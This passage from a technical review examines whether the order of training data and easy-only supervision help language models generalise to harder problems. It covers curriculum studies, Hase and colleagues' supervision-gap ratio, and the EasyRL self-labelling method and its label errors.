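Jia and colleagues' study used models that had only been pretrained. Order may matter more when fine-tuning risks damaging skills a model already has.

In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) started with a 30-billion-parameter model that already did well on science and mathematics competitions. To make its proofs more rigorous, they fine-tuned it on 338,000 solutions from a stronger model, passing over the data four times. They sorted the solutions by perplexity, a measure of how unfamiliar each one was to the starting model. The table shows accuracy on olympiad problems with checkable answers and on a second competition benchmark.

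| Order within each pass | Olympiad answers | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Most unfamiliar first | 55.8% | 40.0% |
| Random | 39.5% | 31.0% |
| Most familiar first | 24.3% | 15.0% |

The 31-point gap between two orders of the same data is the largest effect of order in these fine-tuning studies. Perplexity measures familiarity rather than difficulty, though, so an easy problem solved in a strange style would also have high perplexity. Sorting by perplexity may also have sorted the data by subject, since the solutions covered mathematics, science, code and ordinary instructions.

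The result probably reflects recovery rather than new learning. Li and colleagues say that fine-tuning initially damages the model and its old skills return only with enough training. The best order ends each pass with text close to what the model would have written anyway, which may help it recover, while the worst ends with the most unfamiliar text. Shuffling everything except a familiar final stretch would test whether the unfamiliar opening contributes anything.

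Jiang, Han and colleagues found a weaker pattern in the same direction in *Difficulty Is Not Enough*. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model, already trained to follow instructions, on mathematics solutions. It scored 77.6% on 500 competition problems when trained on the most familiar solutions first and 80.4% when trained in random order, a gap of about one standard error. The familiar-first order preserved instruction-following slightly better, with the model's score on a test of that skill falling from 73.4% to 58.4%, compared with 54.6% for random order.

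The paper's own method divides an estimate of each example's difficulty by an estimate of its usefulness, and trains on the examples with the lowest ratios first. It scored 81.6% on the competition problems, too close to the score for random order to distinguish the two. Its clearest advantage is that it takes less compute. For a corpus of 20 billion tokens, calculating the method's score took about six GPU-hours, while calculating perplexity took about 576, comparable to the training itself.

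### Why other studies report large gains

Earlier studies, including the E2H Reasoner study, reported gains of 20 points or more from curricula in reinforcement learning. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

A curriculum could matter most for a model that starts near zero, because GRPO then has almost nothing to learn from. Mordig and colleagues' models could all solve some of the training problems at the start. The smallest Llama model solved 59% of sums with up to six quantities, so uniform sampling gave it something to learn from immediately. Its accuracy on sums of 16 to 19 quantities rose from 0% to 53% without any ordering. On Motwani and colleagues' chained problems, by contrast, a random mixture of lengths did not improve accuracy on long chains, but a staged schedule did. Both models began close to zero on the long problems, so starting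 ability on those problems does not explain the contrast. The difference seems to be whether skill on short problems transfers to long ones without a staged schedule.

A curriculum looks much better against training on hard problems alone than against a mixture that includes easy ones. All the fixed-data studies above use a mixture as the baseline. In Parashar and colleagues' E2H Reasoner experiments, replacing the hard-only baseline with balanced sampling removes most of the best schedule's gain on Blocksworld but none of it on Countdown, so the choice of baseline does not fully explain the gains. Zhu and colleagues suggest that E2H Reasoner and similar methods did not fix the total budget, but the E2H Reasoner experiments gave every condition the same number of problems.

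Trying many orders and reporting only the best can exaggerate the benefit of ordering. Llama's 20 scores on GSM8K under Jia and colleagues' strict orders ranged from 56.8% to 70.9%. They averaged 63.9%, close to the shuffled run's 62.5%. Reporting only the best order would show a gain of more than eight points over shuffling. If order had no effect, the best of 20 scores would still be about four points above the average because of test sampling. *mR3* (2025), which trains models to judge answers in many languages, tried six orders on a validation set and adopted easy-to-hard because it scored best.

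The 20 scores vary about twice as much as test sampling predicts, so the models themselves differed. Several shuffled baselines would be needed to tell whether the differences come from difficulty order or from ordinary variation between training runs. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) reports a check of this kind for a different training method, with nine runs that differed only in shuffling.

A schedule that ends on hard problems can do well on those problems but worse on average. Zhu and colleagues found that their staged schedules helped in the harder regions of the test, although uniform sampling did better overall. Parashar and colleagues saw their largest gains on the hardest training level, where an easy-to-hard schedule should look best.

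Which order looks best can also depend on whether peak or final performance is compared. *HAMMER* (2025) compared orders in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The best order ignored difficulty and placed dissimilar problems next to each other. Hardest-first training matched it at its peak but then became unstable, while easiest-first training improved more slowly. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), a model learned to write code that builds neural networks. Random order reached about the same best score as the curriculum at most stages, but its results varied more from epoch to epoch, and in one epoch none of the model's 15 attempts worked.

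Mordig and colleagues measured accuracy at the end of a fixed budget, and they note that a curriculum might still change how quickly a model reaches that accuracy.

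## Training on easy data alone compared with curricula

In the head-to-head tests, all the training problems had correct answers, including the hard ones, but correct answers to hard problems are not always available. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite evidence that people with or studying for a PhD get up to 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a model on tasks that people cannot reliably judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, expect this problem to become general once models surpass people, because people will then be able to supervise them only weakly.

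*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. One improves the supervision, for example by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones or having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The other trains on easier tasks and relies on the skill carrying over to hard ones, which amounts to a curriculum without the final, hard stage.

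### What each kind of training needs

| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Questions and correct answers | Questions and correct answers |
| Curriculum | Questions and correct answers | Questions and correct answers, mostly later |
| Easy-only training | Questions and correct answers | Nothing |
| Easy labels plus self-generated labels | Questions and correct answers | Questions only, which the model answers itself |

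In reinforcement learning, a reliable reward can replace the correct answer. For example, a proof checker can reward attempts at a theorem that nobody has proved, so a curriculum can include that theorem. When hard problems have neither known answers nor a reliable check, the remaining options are to train on easy data alone or to use labels the model generates itself. A curriculum also gets feedback on hard problems, so its success does not show that supervision on easy problems is enough.

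Suppose the easy problems are additions without carrying, such as 12 + 34, and the hard ones need carrying, such as 17 + 25. A model that adds each column separately and drops the carry gets every easy problem right but answers 32 to 17 + 25. Uniform sampling and a curriculum both train it on the correct answer, 42, but easy-only training does not. If the model labels the hard problems itself, it trains on its own wrong answer, 32.

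### The 70–100% result

Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of hard training data easy data can provide. Their ratio, the Supervision Gap Recovered, is

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

The ratio is the gain in accuracy on hard test questions over the untrained model from training on easy data, divided by the gain from training on hard data. If the untrained model scores 50%, training on easy data raises this to 58%, and training on hard data instead raises it to 60%, the ratio is 8/10, or 80%.

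The experiments mainly tested Llama 2, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters. Questions were classed as easy or hard by measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. In the main experiment, "training" meant putting up to ten solved examples in the prompt. The ratio was usually between 70% and 100%, and fine-tuning on 160 examples gave broadly similar results.

The ratio becomes unstable when training on hard data raises accuracy only slightly. If hard data raises accuracy from 50% to 52%, an easy-data score of 51% gives a ratio of 50%, and a score of 53% gives 150%. The table shows four of the estimates with their 95% confidence intervals.

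| Hard test questions | Number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| School science, by grade | 1,588 | 96% ± 10 |
| College science | 603 | 97% ± 59 |
| Trivia that combines several facts | 427 | 72% ± 93 |
| Grade-school mathematics, by steps | 333 | 79% ± 60 |

The interval for trivia runs from −21% to 165%, so easy data could be worse than none or much better than hard data. Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, but the p-values for college science and trivia are both 0.079.

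They think the easy examples bring out skills the model acquired in pretraining, and do not claim that the examples teach new ones. A wider gap in difficulty weakened the effect. On college science questions, the ratio was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending a fixed budget on easy data usually gave better accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard data. On the science questions, easy data also gave better results when 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong.

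### A finer measure of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute this result. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models to six public tests, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and if θ is 2 higher, it has an 88% chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted each test's questions by β into ten equal groups, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

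The gains were largest on questions close in difficulty to the training questions and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model, whether the model was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones or the reverse.

Part of the disagreement comes from how difficulty is measured. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with β on grade-school mathematics but −0.08 on competition mathematics, so questions that look hard to people are often not the ones that models get wrong. Another difference is that Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, which may gain less from easy examples. Some of their groups were small, with about 130 questions for grade-school mathematics, so overfitting may explain some of the losses.

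For scalable oversight, how hard a problem is for people matters most, because people have to supply the labels. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) predicted human difficulty ratings from models' internal activity with a correlation of up to 0.88, compared with 0.58 for ratings derived from model performance. The two kinds of rating covered different problems, which may explain part of the gap.

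### Evaluators trained on easier problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, built on the idea that judging a solution is easier than writing one. They trained an evaluator, a model that scores solutions, on competition problems of levels 1 to 3, then used it to score another model's attempts at problems of all five levels. When that model made many attempts at each problem, voting weighted by the evaluator's scores beat a plain majority vote, especially on the harder levels.

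They also used the evaluator's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. This raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 problems from 28.8% to 34.0%, just above the earlier best result of 33.0% from training on all levels. Most of the gain was on the easy problems, levels 1 to 3, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On levels 4 and 5 it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems solved. Another reinforcement learning method reached the same scores without training on any hard questions.

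### Easy, mixed and ordered training in one experiment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, compared easy-only, mixed and ordered training. They trained agents with GRPO in five environments (a shopping site, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game, household tasks and a grid world) and split the tasks into easy and hard by an untrained model's success rate. The table gives the average score on hard test tasks across the five environments.

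| Training tasks | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 22.6 |
| Easy only | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| Hard only | 63.3 | 67.6 |
| Mixed | 64.2 | 66.5 |
| Easy, then hard | 66.7 | 68.5 |
| Hard, then easy | 62.8 | 64.9 |

Training on easy tasks alone gave 94% of the gain from training on hard tasks for the smaller model and 88% for the larger one. These ratios are more stable than those from question answering because training on hard tasks added more than 45 points. Much of what an agent learns in this kind of environment, such as which actions are valid, probably applies to both easy and hard tasks.

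For both models, training on easy tasks and then hard ones scored about six points higher than training on easy tasks alone. The evidence that this order beats training on a mixture is weaker. On hard tasks, easy-then-hard training had the best score in four of the five environments for the smaller model but in only two for the larger one. The larger model's result for mixture training also contains an error, because its overall score on household tasks is lower than both its easy and its hard score. Hard-then-easy training scored about four points lower than easy-then-hard training, so finishing on hard tasks seems to matter.

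The cost of leaving out hard problems varies by task:

- **Counting:** in *Learning from Less* (2026), models trained on easy questions failed on harder ones, while models trained on a mixture did about equally well at every level.
- **Graph problems:** in the same study, models trained on easy questions did slightly better overall. The limit on answer length held all the models back on harder graphs.
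- **Code:** *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that easy problems gave the fastest early progress, but medium ones gave better results on medium and hard tests. Training only on hard problems was slow because rewards were sparse.
- **Synthetic word problems:** Mordig and colleagues' models improved greatly on problems longer than any in training, whatever the order.

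*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared five models, each trained at a single difficulty level, on a test with equal numbers of problems from every level. The models trained on the two hardest levels scored best on average. But hard-only training can fail completely, as it did on Blocksworld with the smallest E2H Reasoner model.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that training on very easy questions and training on very hard ones gave average scores within two points of each other, and that both generally scored lower than training on a varied mixture. Its method uses a stronger model to supervise the answers, so the hard questions still had capable supervision.

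### Labelling the hard problems with the model's own answers

EasyRL, a method from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, falls between easy-only training and a curriculum. It uses 20,000 mathematics problems rated for difficulty from 1 to 10. The model gets correct answers to 2,000 problems rated 3 to 4.5, and only the questions for 18,000 problems rated 5 to 10. Training works as follows:

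1. Train the model with GRPO on the 2,000 labelled problems.
2. Have it attempt each unlabelled problem twice. If the two answers match, use that answer as the label.
3. If they differ, show the model both answers and ask it to choose one or solve the problem again. Keep the least uncertain 30% of these labels.
4. Train with GRPO on the labelled problems and the newly labelled ones together.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the problems that still have no label.

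Yu and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of the answers. With only two attempts, every pair of different answers has the same entropy, so their formula cannot rank the problems in step 3. That step supplies most of the labels. In the first round with the smallest model, about 4,500 labels came from answers that differed and 3,000 from answers that matched.

The next table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests after three rounds.

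| Training | Correct answers supplied | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.6 | 38.5 | 21.4 |
| GRPO on easy problems | 2,000 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 23.6 |
| EasyRL | 2,000 | 40.3 | 50.6 | 24.9 |
| GRPO on all problems | 20,000 | 39.5 | 49.5 | – |

EasyRL scored 4.6 and 7.3 points higher than easy-only GRPO on the two Qwen models, but only 1.3 points higher on Llama. The Qwen gains appear on all three of the larger tests, so they are probably real, although EasyRL trained on many more problems. Given only 200 correct answers, EasyRL still scored 38.2% and 47.4% on the Qwen models.

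The claim that EasyRL beats training with all the correct answers (full labels) is much weaker. The average gives equal weight to each test, including AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. With EasyRL, the smaller Qwen model solved three more AIME questions than with full labels but did worse on all three larger tests. The larger model solved two more AIME questions with EasyRL, but without AIME its average would be slightly lower than with full labels.

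Yu and colleagues also report that the gains carry over to graduate-level science. The smallest model rose from 1.5% to 19.4%, but the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model probably started so low because it mostly failed to give its answer in the required form. The larger Qwen model's rise from 24.1% to 30.6% is better evidence of transfer.

### When matching answers are wrong

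Matching answers are a good label only if the model's most common answer is correct. Suppose the model solves a problem correctly in 30% of attempts, makes one particular mistake in 50%, and rarely gives the same answer twice in the rest. Two attempts then match about 34% of the time, and 74% of those matches are the mistake. Requiring four matching attempts would raise that share to 89%, because a stricter requirement favours the most common answer.

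In GRPO, a wrong label does little harm if the model never produces that answer, because every attempt fails. It does much more harm if it matches a common mistake. In this example, half the attempts would be rewarded for being wrong, and GRPO's updates tend to be largest at that success rate.

The next table covers the smallest model's labels. Yu and colleagues could check these labels against the correct answers, which they had withheld from training.

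| Round | Problems without a label | New labels | Two answers matched | Reported label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 7,483 | 16.5% | 31.9% |
| 2 | 10,517 | 4,078 | 12.5% | 24.7% |
| 3 | 6,439 | 2,284 | 7.8% | 13.8% |

It is unclear whether the accuracy is a share of the new labels or of all the problems in that round. If it is a share of the new labels, two thirds of them were wrong in the first round and six sevenths in the third. If it is a share of all the problems, at least 23% of the new labels were wrong in the first round and at least 61% in the third. Later rounds label only the leftover problems, so the method never corrects an earlier label.

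Performance stopped improving at about the same point. The smallest model's average was 40.3% after three rounds, 40.4% after four and 39.5% after five. Yu and colleagues attribute this to accumulated wrong labels. They also compared five settings for the share of uncertain labels to keep, and the 30% they adopted did best on the test problems. Someone without correct answers to hard problems could not tune the method this way or tell when to stop.

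Lee and colleagues reduced this risk in their self-labelled arithmetic by having separately trained models vote. EasyRL's two attempts come from the same model, so they are more likely to share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar concern about using AI systems to check AI research, because systems with the same weights and training data tend to make correlated errors.

### What the hard stage corrects

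Training on easy problems can leave a model with a rule that works only on easy problems. Its loss on those problems is then already low, so more easy training barely changes it. Hard problems with correct answers produce a high loss where the rule fails. In the addition example, a model that drops the carry gets every easy sum right but misses the sum whose answer is 42. The clearest theoretical case is Cornacchia and Mossel's parity task, where training only on easy data would have left the network at chance accuracy.

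A hard stage corrects a model only if the model can learn from the hard problems. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested this limit by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to search graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, mixed equally with easier graphs. When the easy graphs had branches of two nodes, the model learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to search. When they had two branches, it often explored only two branches before answering. In both cases it solved only the easy graphs and never earned the reward on the hard ones, although that reward was reliable. A worked solution could have helped.

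Without correct answers or a reliable reward for hard problems, it is also difficult to tell whether easy-only training has worked. Hase, Sun, Yu and their colleagues all measured success with hard answers that they had kept out of training. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this is impossible for a task nobody can judge. Researchers would then need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to judge the task. To test such methods, Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, and finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends.
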